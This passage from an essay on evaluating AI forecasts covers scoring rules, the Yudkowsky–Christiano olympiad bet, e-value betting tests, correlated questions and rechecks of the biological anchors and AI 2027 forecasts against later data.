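A scorer can also score a median date by treating every date after the cut-off as the cut-off and then taking the absolute error. If the cut-off is the end of 2026 and AGI hasn't arrived by then, a median at the end of 2024 has an error of two years so far, while medians of 2030 and 2060 both have an error of zero. Taggart and colleagues prove that no comparable method works for a mean date. A forecaster who moves 5% of her probability from 2040 to the year 3000 raises her mean by 48 years, but no observation before 2040 can help show whether she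 was right to move it.

The same method helps when an AI's ability exceeds what a test can measure. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. She added that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. If METR can establish only that the horizon is above some limit, a scorer can use the total probability she gave to horizons above that limit.

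### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk, looked for a forecast they disagreed on. Yudkowsky expects AI takeoff to be sudden, while Christiano thinks it will more likely be gradual. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave gold an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano gave him an opportunity to raise that figure, then treated it as exactly 16%.

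They staked credit as forecasters, which Christiano measured in bits. The difference between their logarithmic scores would be

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky if an AI won gold,

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano if none did.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could each expect to outscore the other. Christiano would gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits on average if his 8% were right, and Yudkowsky would gain about 0.05 bits if his 16% were right.

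In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. One commenter on Christiano's post thought this was close to a win for Yudkowsky but didn't yet meet the terms. A prediction market on the question rose to 93% and later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky therefore won his one bit. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and both models failed to solve it in 2025, but Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that, so the two couldn't be scored against each other on it.

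Commenters disagreed about how much one bit should matter. Christiano had first written that anyone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark to a footnote. Another commenter pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

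Each factor is a reasonable answer to a different question. For the stated forecasts, the likelihood ratio is exactly 2. For the theories behind them, it depends on how closely the forecasts follow from the theories. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the 16% and the 8% really follow from the two theories, and a 90% chance that they were rough guesses and that either theory would make gold 12% likely. The ratio for the theories is then

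(0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 12%) / (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 12%) = 12.4 / 11.6 ≈ 1.07.

Christiano had said in advance that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. This implies that he thought gold about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be hard, and that to be consistent he would have to drop to about 28% if no AI won. In the same post, he explained why the bet was a poor test of his general views. He had never worked on theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His claim that progress is continuous applied to crowded fields, and few people had invested in this one. He thought many other questions bore more directly on takeoff, but the two men couldn't find a disagreement on any of them.

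Yudkowsky's 16% was not carefully derived from his theory either, since he had said he would need to look into the question further. Another commenter, using no theory of takeoff, gave gold a 30% chance and described this as just an intuition. That forecast scored 1.9 bits better than Christiano's and 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's.

The choice of problems in 2025 also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, that put five of the six problems at medium or easier. That had happened only once before since 2000. Google had announced in May that one of its models had solved a harder problem from the US olympiad, so the gold showed that the models had become more reliable, not that they had a new ability. The sixth problem was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had raised his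 probability of gold because he anticipated some luck of this kind. He wrote that with four contests in which to win, one would quite probably be easy.

### When the choice of rule decides the winner

On a single yes-or-no question, the forecaster who gave the outcome the higher probability wins under every strictly proper scoring rule, so Yudkowsky would have won on the Brier score too. With two or more questions, the choice of rule can change who wins. Suppose two events both happen, after forecaster A gave each of them 60% and forecaster B gave them 99% and 42%. A wins on the Brier score, and B wins on the logarithmic score.

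| Total penalty | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1600 + 0.1600 = 0.3200 | 0.0001 + 0.3364 = 0.3365 |
| Logarithmic score, in bits | 0.74 + 0.74 ≈ 1.47 | 0.01 + 1.25 ≈ 1.27 |

Both events happened, and A has the better Brier score while B has the better logarithmic score. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio between the forecasts. B's 99% on the first event is 1.65 times A's 60%, while A's 60% on the second is 1.43 times B's 42%. The Brier score squares each forecast's distance from the outcome, so B loses more ground to A on the second event, where it missed by 58 points, than it gains on the first.

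Waghmare and Ziegel explain that different strictly proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A forecaster who always gives the correct probabilities will still win in the long run under any of these rules. Waghmare and Ziegel see no way to avoid disagreements over imperfect forecasters, and advise choosing a rule that suits the purpose of the forecasts.

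The choice of scoring rule can matter a lot for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers an event with a true probability of 0.1%. A forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 0.2%, because zero is closer to the true probability. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Someone who says that an AI catastrophe is impossible could therefore lead a Brier ranking for decades, but a single catastrophe would permanently put them last under the logarithmic score.

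Instead of trying two rules and seeing whether they pick the same winner, the two sides can check every proper rule at once. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, do this by considering the decisions that people might base on a forecast. Suppose a company can insure itself against an event, and the insurance costs a fraction θ of the loss it would prevent. The company should buy the insurance if the probability of the event is above θ. Compared with someone who knew the outcome, a company that follows the forecast p loses

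- θ if p is above θ and the event doesn't happen, because it paid for nothing;
- 1 − θ if p is at or below θ and the event happens, because it was uninsured;
- nothing otherwise.

With some technical exceptions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds θ. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score uses the weight 1 / (θ(1 − θ)), which is much larger when θ is near 0 or 1.

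Ehm and colleagues call a plot of the average loss against θ a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper rule, but if the curves cross, which forecaster does better depends on the rule. The table gives some points on the curves for A and B.

| Threshold θ | Average loss, A | Average loss, B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
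| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Model A does better for thresholds between 42% and 60%, and model B does better between 60% and 99%. A company that insures against anything more likely than not would have done better using model A, and one that acts only above 90% would have done better using model B. Comparing the models by threshold is more useful than calling them equally good.

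It may be uncommon for one forecaster to beat another at every threshold. When Ehm and colleagues applied the method to artificial data imitating ten members of the public forecasting 21 world events, this happened in only three of the 45 possible pairs. They also compared human judgement with a statistical model, as AI forecasters need to. Over 186 quarters, a panel of professional economists beat a model based on interest rates at every threshold when forecasting whether the US was in recession, although the panel's lead was statistically clear only at low thresholds.

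### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

The AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly around the end of 2024, to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives their median forecasts. Figures in brackets include o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

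| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
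| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. The largest error was on revenue, partly because the starting value, which should have been about $6.4 billion, was out of date. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right starting value, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have said $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue. She reports that she forecast about $17 billion and was too high on most benchmarks.

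Some forecasters also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. The 58% is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because all 111 revenue ranges were for the same outcome, so one surprise could make many of them miss.

Another set of questions asked whether OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody can score that question. The three medians have a total Brier score of 0.77, slightly worse than the 0.75 for forecasting 50% each time. Their logarithmic score is also slightly worse, at 3.1 bits compared with 3. Three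 decisions by one company are too few to show much, but the forecasters were clearly surprised by how much help AI could give to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups performed about equally well on the benchmark questions. The short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the longer-timeline group averaged 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

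Even clearly better forecasts of benchmark scores wouldn't have shown whose timeline was right. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and human-level AI to arrive late if they think benchmarks capture little of what such an AI would need. How much benchmarks capture is a crucial disagreement between Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Lifland and Erdil could both have predicted the score of 1.13 exactly and still disagreed by decades about AGI.

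Revenue bears more directly on their disagreement, because customers pay for AI that is useful. The survey's forecasters were probably more optimistic about near-term AI than almost anyone else, and revenue was still nearly twice their median forecast. This is some evidence against the view that AI is becoming impressive much faster than it is becoming useful. But Erdil could accept several years of rapid growth from a small base and still expect that growth to slow long before AI can do every job.

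## Accumulating evidence across many forecasts

Yudkowsky's win over Christiano gave a likelihood ratio of 2 from one question. Comparing two models of AI progress usually takes many questions, so a scorer has to combine the results and decide how large the total must be before luck is no longer a good explanation.

### Betting against a forecaster

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) proposes testing forecasters by betting against them at their own odds. Suppose A and B forecast the same questions. A bettor starts with $1 of real or play money, and A must sell the bettor any bet at A's odds. If A gives an event 30%, a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 70 cents.

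The bettor spends all her money on each question and divides it according to B's probabilities. If B says 50%, she spends 50 cents on each side, which buys 1.67 tickets for the event and 0.71 tickets against it. She will therefore end up with either $1.67 or $0.71. In general, if A says a and B says b, her money is multiplied by

b / a if the event happens,

(1 − b) / (1 − a) if it doesn't.

These are the likelihood ratios for B over A. The table follows her through five questions.

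| Question | A | B | Did it happen? | Factor | Bettor's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | Yes | 50 / 30 = 1.67 | $1.67 |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | Yes | 60 / 40 = 1.50 | $2.50 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | No | 70 / 80 = 0.875 | $2.19 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Yes | 50 / 50 = 1 | $2.19 |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | Yes | 80 / 60 = 1.33 | $2.92 |

The factor by which her money has grown, about 2.9, is called an e-value. A large e-value is evidence against A, and the customary threshold is 20. If A's probabilities are right, every bet is fair, so on average the bettor neither gains nor loses. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, because otherwise she could plan to stop at $20 and expect to finish with more than $1. By the same reasoning, her chance of ever reaching $2.92 could be as high as 34% even if A is right. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might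 be conclusive. Even if all five events had happened, the e-value would have been only 5, so these five questions could not have produced strong evidence.

If the bettor had put everything on the event each time, she would have lost it all on the third question. Splitting her money in proportion to B's probabilities makes it grow fastest in the long run if B is right. She can check her total after every question, stop when she likes, or choose new questions based on the results, as long as she places each bet before its outcome is known. But she has to count all the money she staked. If a critic runs 20 separate tests against A, loses $1 on each of the first 19, and turns the last dollar into $20, they have staked $20 and got $20 back.

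An ordinary significance test can reject A because of a result that fits A better than B. Suppose A forecasts a mean of 0 and B a mean of 37, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the result is 16.5. Under A, a result at least that high had less than a 5% chance, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects A. But 16.5 is even more surprising under B, and a bettor who used B's probabilities to bet at A's odds would be left with 48 cents of each dollar staked.

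Shafer's critics have asked how to choose the bet. Greenland (2021) argues in *There are natural scores* that the betting score should suit the goals of the study, since mathematics allows infinitely many. Shafer suggests a formula that converts a result significant at the 5% level into a betting score of 3.5, while the logarithmic score Greenland finds more natural gives 3.0. Choosing the bet is a problem mainly when someone tests a forecaster without a rival in mind, because if B has published forecasts, they determine the bet.

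### What a large e-value shows

A large e-value against A doesn't show that B is right, because the same record could also discredit B. Suppose A gives every question in a series 10%, B gives every question 60%, and 40% of the events happen. A bettor who used B's forecasts to bet against A would increase her money by about 26% per question and turn $1 into $20 after about 13 questions. But somebody who had guessed 40% could bet against B and turn $1 into $20 after about 37 questions.

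A small e-value doesn't show that A is right either. If the bettor loses most of her money, A's probabilities probably fit events better than B's, but a bettor with different ideas might easily have made money betting against A. Shafer says the lesson may be to try a rather different bet next time.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far apart the forecasts are. The table assumes that B is right, and that A's forecast is the same on every question, and so is B's. It shows how many questions it takes for the average logarithm of the bettor's money to reach the logarithm of $20.

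| A's forecast | B's forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 30% | 70% | 9 |
| 40% | 60% | 37 |
| 50% | 60% | 149 |
| 50% | 55% | about 600 |

An unlucky bettor would need more questions. With disagreements like those in the five-question example, she would typically need about 52. A few dozen AI questions could therefore be enough to discredit a forecaster who is often off by 20 percentage points, provided that the questions are independent and someone else has given much better probabilities. They would not be enough to distinguish between two forecasters who usually differ by five points.

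### Showing that one forecaster has done better

For someone choosing between AI models A and B, whether B has forecast better than A is a more useful question than whether A's probabilities are exactly right, since B's probably aren't either. Comparing the two also takes more evidence.

*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022) constructs e-values for this question. B has the better expected Brier score if the chance of the event is closer to B's forecast than to A's. If A says 40% and B says 60%, the midpoint is 50%. The bettor therefore buys her tickets at odds based on 50% instead of A's 40%, and if the event happens, her money is multiplied by 60 / 50 = 1.2 instead of 1.5. On the five questions above, the factors are 1.25, 1.2, 0.93, 1 and 1.14, and the e-value is 1.6 instead of 2.9.

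Even a large e-value of this kind is evidence only against the hypothesis that A is at least as good as B on every question. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. With enough data, a test would reject the hypothesis that she is never better than her rival, and a careless reader might conclude that she is the better forecaster overall.

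Choe and Ramdas estimate the average difference instead. After each outcome, they subtract one forecaster's score from the other's, update the running average and put a margin of error around it. The resulting intervals form a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average difference up to its own point in the series, however long the series runs. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee only for a single time chosen in advance. Checking repeatedly without the guarantee can cause many more false alarms. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, a conventional test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 12% of the time when the user could stop early at any of three points.

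The "true average difference" is the average difference in scores we would expect, given the chance of each event just before its outcome. Choe and Ramdas assume nothing about how those chances arise. The chances can change abruptly, or depend on earlier outcomes or on the forecasts themselves. They can also all be 0 or 1, so someone who thinks every outcome was settled in advance can still use the method, although the true difference is then the same as the observed one. The main requirement is that the scores be bounded, as the Brier score is but the logarithmic score is not.

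A test of the method used 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019 to compare FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with those based on bookmakers' odds. The e-value of 2,979 is overwhelming evidence that the bookmakers did better, but their advantage was tiny, between 0.0006 and 0.0027 on the Brier score. Baseball is hard to predict, and the bookmakers beat even a forecaster who always says 50% by only 0.007 to 0.011. Their lead over FiveThirtyEight became clear only after about 10,000 games. Over the seven games of the 2019 World Series, a bettor who relied on the bookmakers' probabilities and bet at FiveThirtyEight's odds would have turned $1 into about $1.09.

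No AI forecaster will have 10,000 questions. Suppose A says 40% and B says 60% on each of 50 questions, and B is right about the chances. B's expected lead on the Brier score is 0.04 per question, but the simplest of Choe and Ramdas's intervals extends about 0.086 either side of the observed average lead. The margin would fall below 0.04 only after around 230 questions. So the 37 questions that would typically discredit A are far too few to show, by this method, that B has done better.

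E-values give weaker evidence than conventional tests partly because they assume less. Henzi and Ziegel compared two methods of forecasting rain at four European airports, one designed for rainfall and one for general use. For forecasts five days ahead at Brussels, the rainfall method had the better Brier score over about 1,700 days (0.161 against 0.171). A conventional test gave a p-value of 0.0002, which is normally very strong evidence, but the e-value was only 17. The conventional test relies on hard-to-check assumptions about how the weather varies over time. Such assumptions are even harder to defend for AI progress, where a new training method can change the pace within months.

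Choe and Ramdas also distinguish between which model has forecast better so far and which will forecast better in the future. Their intervals describe past performance, and extending them to the future requires assuming that it will resemble the past. A model that forecast AI well while companies could double their spending every year might do badly once those companies run out of money.

### Questions that resolve together

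The most common mistake in combining forecasts about AI is to treat connected questions as separate evidence. Suppose A gives a 40% chance, and B an 80% chance, to an AI passing a law exam this year, and both give the same probabilities for an accountancy exam. If both events happen, each has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of B, and multiplying gives 4. But if everyone knew that a single new AI system would pass both exams or neither, the two questions were really one event, and the correct ratio is 2. With ten such exams, multiplying would give 1,024, making a single event look like conclusive evidence.

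The bettor couldn't have made this mistake with real tickets. Both exams were undecided when she placed her bets, so she couldn't have bet her winnings from one on the other. She would have had to split her dollar, and 50 cents on each exam would have become $2 in total.

Multiplying the ratios is safe if the forecasters can revise their forecasts between outcomes. If the law result comes out first, both A and B should raise their forecasts for accountancy to 100%. The second ratio is then 1, and the product is correctly 2. The problem comes from using forecasts that haven't been revised, which AI surveys routinely do. In the AI Digest's survey, a single strong model could have raised many of the benchmark scores at once.

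Henzi and Ziegel had the same difficulty with rain. When someone forecasts five days ahead, Tuesday's forecast is due before anyone knows whether Monday's was right. They split the forecasts into five series, each containing every fifth day, multiply within each series and average the five products. If a survey collects all its forecasts on one day, every question needs its own series, so the scorer can only average. For the five questions in the earlier table, this gives

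(1.67 + 1.5 + 0.875 + 1 + 1.33) / 5 ≈ 1.28.

This figure is valid however closely the questions are connected, but using it discards a lot of evidence if they aren't connected. The 2.9 is right only if both forecasters treated the questions as independent, or would have given the same probabilities after seeing the earlier answers.

Even a moderate correlation between questions can remove most of the information in a long list of them. If the surprises on n questions have an average correlation of r, the average surprise is about as noisy as it would be with n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. For 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, this is 40 / 12.7, or about three. The correlation among AI questions could be higher or lower, and nobody can estimate it well from one year's results. But a forecaster who gets 30 benchmark questions right in a year of fast AI progress may have been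 right only about the pace of progress.

A better solution is to ask for joint forecasts. Suppose A gives 30% to an AI passing both exams and B gives 70%. If an AI passes both, the ratio is 70 / 30 = 2.3 in B's favor, and nobody has to guess how closely the exams are connected. The drawback is that the number of forecasts needed grows quickly, from four combinations of answers for two questions to 1,024 for ten.

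### How seismologists removed a biased assumption

When seismologists began comparing earthquake models, they had to deal with connected events, and their first solution favoured some models over others. In the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment, a five-year comparison that began in California in 2006, modellers submitted the number of earthquakes they expected in each small area and magnitude range. If a model expects 10 earthquakes and 15 happen, the scorer can't calculate a likelihood without also knowing how probable the model made 15.

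The organisers filled the gap by assuming that the counts followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a given average rate. But earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, and some models are designed to represent this. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of a quiet year with five earthquakes and a 10% chance of a year with a large cluster of 55. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10 earthquakes. Under a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of 55 or more is far below one in a billion. If the cluster occurred, the test would reject the model because of the Poisson assumption, which isn't part of the model, even though the model gave the cluster a 10% chance.

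The question-begging objection holds against this test, but seismologists still thought the models could be compared. In later tests, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group that runs such comparisons, let modellers submit thousands of simulated earthquake histories instead of a table of averages. These tests compare the observed earthquakes with the spread of each model's own simulations, so they can accommodate both models that predict clusters and models that predict independent earthquakes.

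AI modellers could do the same by publishing their individual simulation runs. If an AI passes both exams in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the joint forecast is 30%, and the scorer doesn't have to assume anything about how the exams are connected. However, a combination that never occurs in the runs would get a probability of zero, so the modeller would have to say in advance how much probability to reserve for outcomes the simulation missed. Forecasters without a simulation would have to make joint forecasts by judgement, perhaps for only a few important pairs of questions.

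### Passing a test without knowing anything

So far, we have assumed that forecasters are trying to predict events, but they could instead try to pass the test. One popular test, calibration, requires that about 40% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 40% chance happen, and likewise for every other percentage. If a survey asks both whether each of ten events will happen and whether it won't, someone who answers 50% every time will be perfectly calibrated.

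Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events by choosing forecasts partly at random. Suppose events have happened too often when she said 40% and too rarely when she said 50%. She picks one of these two numbers at random. If she picks 50%, her record improves if the next event happens, and if she picks 40%, it improves if the event doesn't happen. Even an opponent who controls the events can't reliably damage her record, because he doesn't know which number she will pick.

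Alvaro Sandroni and others extended this result far beyond calibration. According to *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, if someone who knows the true probabilities can pass a test by reporting them, someone who knows nothing can also pass it by forecasting strategically. Olszewski (2015) surveys these results in *Calibration and Expert Testing* and notes that the strategic forecaster needs to know only the test. The theorems cover tests that satisfy the prequential principle, since these tests use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes.

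Such theorems rest on treating the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Suppose nature chooses, with equal chances, between a coin that lands heads 10% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. A forecaster who knows only this can say 50% for the first toss and adjust as she sees the results. Her forecasts are correct for the whole set-up, including nature's choice of coin, so a test that passes every honest informed forecaster must pass her. The same holds for any other random method nature might use. A standard theorem about games then implies that she has a single randomised strategy that passes the test whatever nature does.

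The argument fails if a second forecaster knows which coin is being tossed. He says 90% from the first toss while she is still saying 50%, and the outcomes favour him. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove in *Comparative testing of experts* that a simple test based on the forecasters' reputations can identify which of two forecasters is informed. The tester doesn't need to know the true probabilities beforehand and can reach any desired accuracy in a fixed time. The test compares the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, much as the bettor does.

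*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends calibration to several forecasters. Its test, cross-calibration, groups questions by the combination of forecasts they received. For example, one group contains all the questions on which A says 30% and B says 40%. If events happen on 40% of these questions, B passes and A fails. If events happen on 60%, both fail. Two forecasters can't both pass if they keep disagreeing by more than a small margin. In the long run, an informed forecaster passes with probability 1, and an ignorant one competing with him fails except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

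Stewart shows that a tester can generally catch an ignorant forecaster without comparing them to a rival, if the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely and accepts a small risk of failing an informed forecaster. But two sides that disagree about AI would probably disagree about those starting beliefs too. Comparing forecasters avoids that dispute, although Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, found that researchers had almost entirely ignored comparative tests.

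Deliberate manipulation is probably a small danger in AI forecasting, because the strategies rely on long sequences with regular feedback. The theorems matter more as a warning about what a good record means, since an AI model that has been well calibrated on its own may have learned little except how often questions of a certain type resolve yes. Comparing it with a rival that disagrees makes the record more informative, but the strongest guarantees for comparative tests require one forecaster to know the true probabilities, and probably no one does for AI. Feinberg and Stewart also show that two ignorant forecasters will almost never both pass a stricter version of their test. However, the stricter test also fails some informed forecasters, and it can fail both forecasters being compared.

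## Checking a model's parts against the record

Scoring rules and bets need outcomes, and nobody can score "AGI by 2035" yet. But a model that calculates its date from other quantities also makes claims about those quantities, and anyone can check some of them now. These quantities are the model's inputs and its intermediate outputs, meaning anything it calculates on the way to its main result, such as the size of the largest training run in 2026. The check has four steps:

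1. List the model's inputs and intermediate outputs, along with anything important it leaves out.
2. Work out what each of them implied for today.
3. Compare those values with the best measurements available.
4. Recalculate the forecast with the measured values, first changing one at a time and then all together.

Changing one value at a time shows which errors matter, since a tenfold error in one input can barely move the date while a smaller error in another moves it by a decade. The check largely avoids the question-begging objection because it tests the quantities the model itself uses, not a rival's. But it doesn't work on a forecaster who gives only a date, so it exposes detailed models to criticism that vague ones avoid.

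### Biological anchors after six years

Cotra published the inputs to her biological anchors model in 2020, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares them with later data. At its core the model is a division:

years until AGI = log(computing power needed / computing power available) / log(yearly growth factor)

"Computing power" here means effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computers. If researchers find a way to train the same AI with half the calculations, effective computing power doubles.

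Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. She left out changes in the length of training runs, a fairly small omission. Her large error was about algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's later estimate is about 200%. Altogether, she expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold each year, but on Epoch's figures it grew 10.7-fold. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap.

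According to Astral Codex Ten, the model had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long that takes at different constant rates.

| Values used | Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecasts | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Epoch's estimate for algorithms, Cotra's for the rest | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch's estimates for everything | 10.7-fold | 12 |

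These results differ from those of the model itself, which doesn't hold growth constant and had a median of about 2053. But they show why correcting algorithms alone has most of the effect. The strangest inputs mattered much less. Cotra averaged several guesses about how much computing power AGI needs, including the total amount of calculation by all animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible guess barely changes the estimates.

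Cotra based her estimate of 30% improvement a year mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems. The study found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She thought progress towards AGI would be slower than progress on a narrow, well-defined problem, so she lengthened the halving time, and 30% a year corresponds to about 32 months. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the image task was easy, with little room left to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

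Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values for such important inputs, which made its forecast too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's median forecasts predict. Using a range would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The other evidence Cotra cited suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, or improvements of 26% to 90% a year, so even that whole range would have excluded 200% a year.

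### What the correction does to the date

Astral Codex Ten reports that a recalculation with Epoch's numbers gives AGI in 2030, and takes this as a sign that the model was nearly right. The recalculation used a different model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. It builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The details appear to be in *Takeoff speeds update*, and they make the result less impressive. (The two accounts also differ slightly on growth: the update has effective computing power growing about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings.)

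The update makes two changes. The first is faster growth, which alone moves the date at which AI could do all the work in the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The second cuts the computing power such an AI would need from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², which alone moves the date to 2032. Together they give late 2028. The update's headline date of 2030 is a mean that also reflects an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario.

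Only the first change replaces an input with something close to a measurement. The second depends on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The update then applies Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective computing power. It describes this step as the more debatable one and says the percentage is hard to ground in data. The date is 2026 with a guess of 10% and other optimistic settings, and 2035 with a guess of 1% and pessimistic settings. So the measured growth rates account for about half of the shift, and new judgement for the rest.

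Some critics of biological anchors suspect the report would have reached an unsurprising date whatever the data showed. If Cotra had put algorithmic progress at 200% in 2020 and seen a date around 2030, she might have doubted the result and raised her estimate of the computing power AGI needs. In that case, correcting one input and keeping the rest fixed gives a forecast that nobody would have made.

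This suspicion is hard to test because nobody can rerun 2020. Cotra did acknowledge "massive room for judgment" in how far to lengthen the halving time, and Astral Codex Ten notes that her smaller errors all pointed in the same direction as the large one. But three or four errors can easily share a direction by chance, and she gave reasons for her adjustment that didn't mention the final date. The critics have a stronger case about credit. Under the prequential principle, a forecaster is judged on the forecasts she issued, and Cotra issued 30% and a median in the 2050s. The recalculated 2030 is a new forecast that will have to be tested against events.

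The outcome hasn't settled the question of the 2050s either. AGI hasn't arrived, and Astral Codex Ten calls that date implausible because most current forecasts are earlier. Yudkowsky, who rejected Cotra's method, expected AGI before 2050 because either existing techniques would succeed quickly or researchers would find new ones. His conclusion looks better than hers at present, but he gave few intermediate numbers that anyone could check. People also disagree about whether his reasoning held up. Some see the "reasoning" models of 2024, which use more computing power on each answer, as the sort of new technique he predicted, while Astral Codex Ten thinks the change was too small to count.

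### Grading a scenario by its pace

The *AI 2027* scenario describes events month by month, so it has far more parts than Cotra's model. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast AI has progressed relative to the scenario. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Some of the results follow.

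| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Depends on which curve counts as the prediction | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

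The last row has two values because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. AI progressed at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but slightly faster than in a typical run of the underlying model that matches the scenario's timing.

The overall figure was about 65%, ranging from 58% to 66% depending on the method. These figures average the predictions within each category and then average the categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative than measures of what AI can do. That argument is reasonable, and it counts against the scenario, but the choice of method changes the result by up to 26 points.

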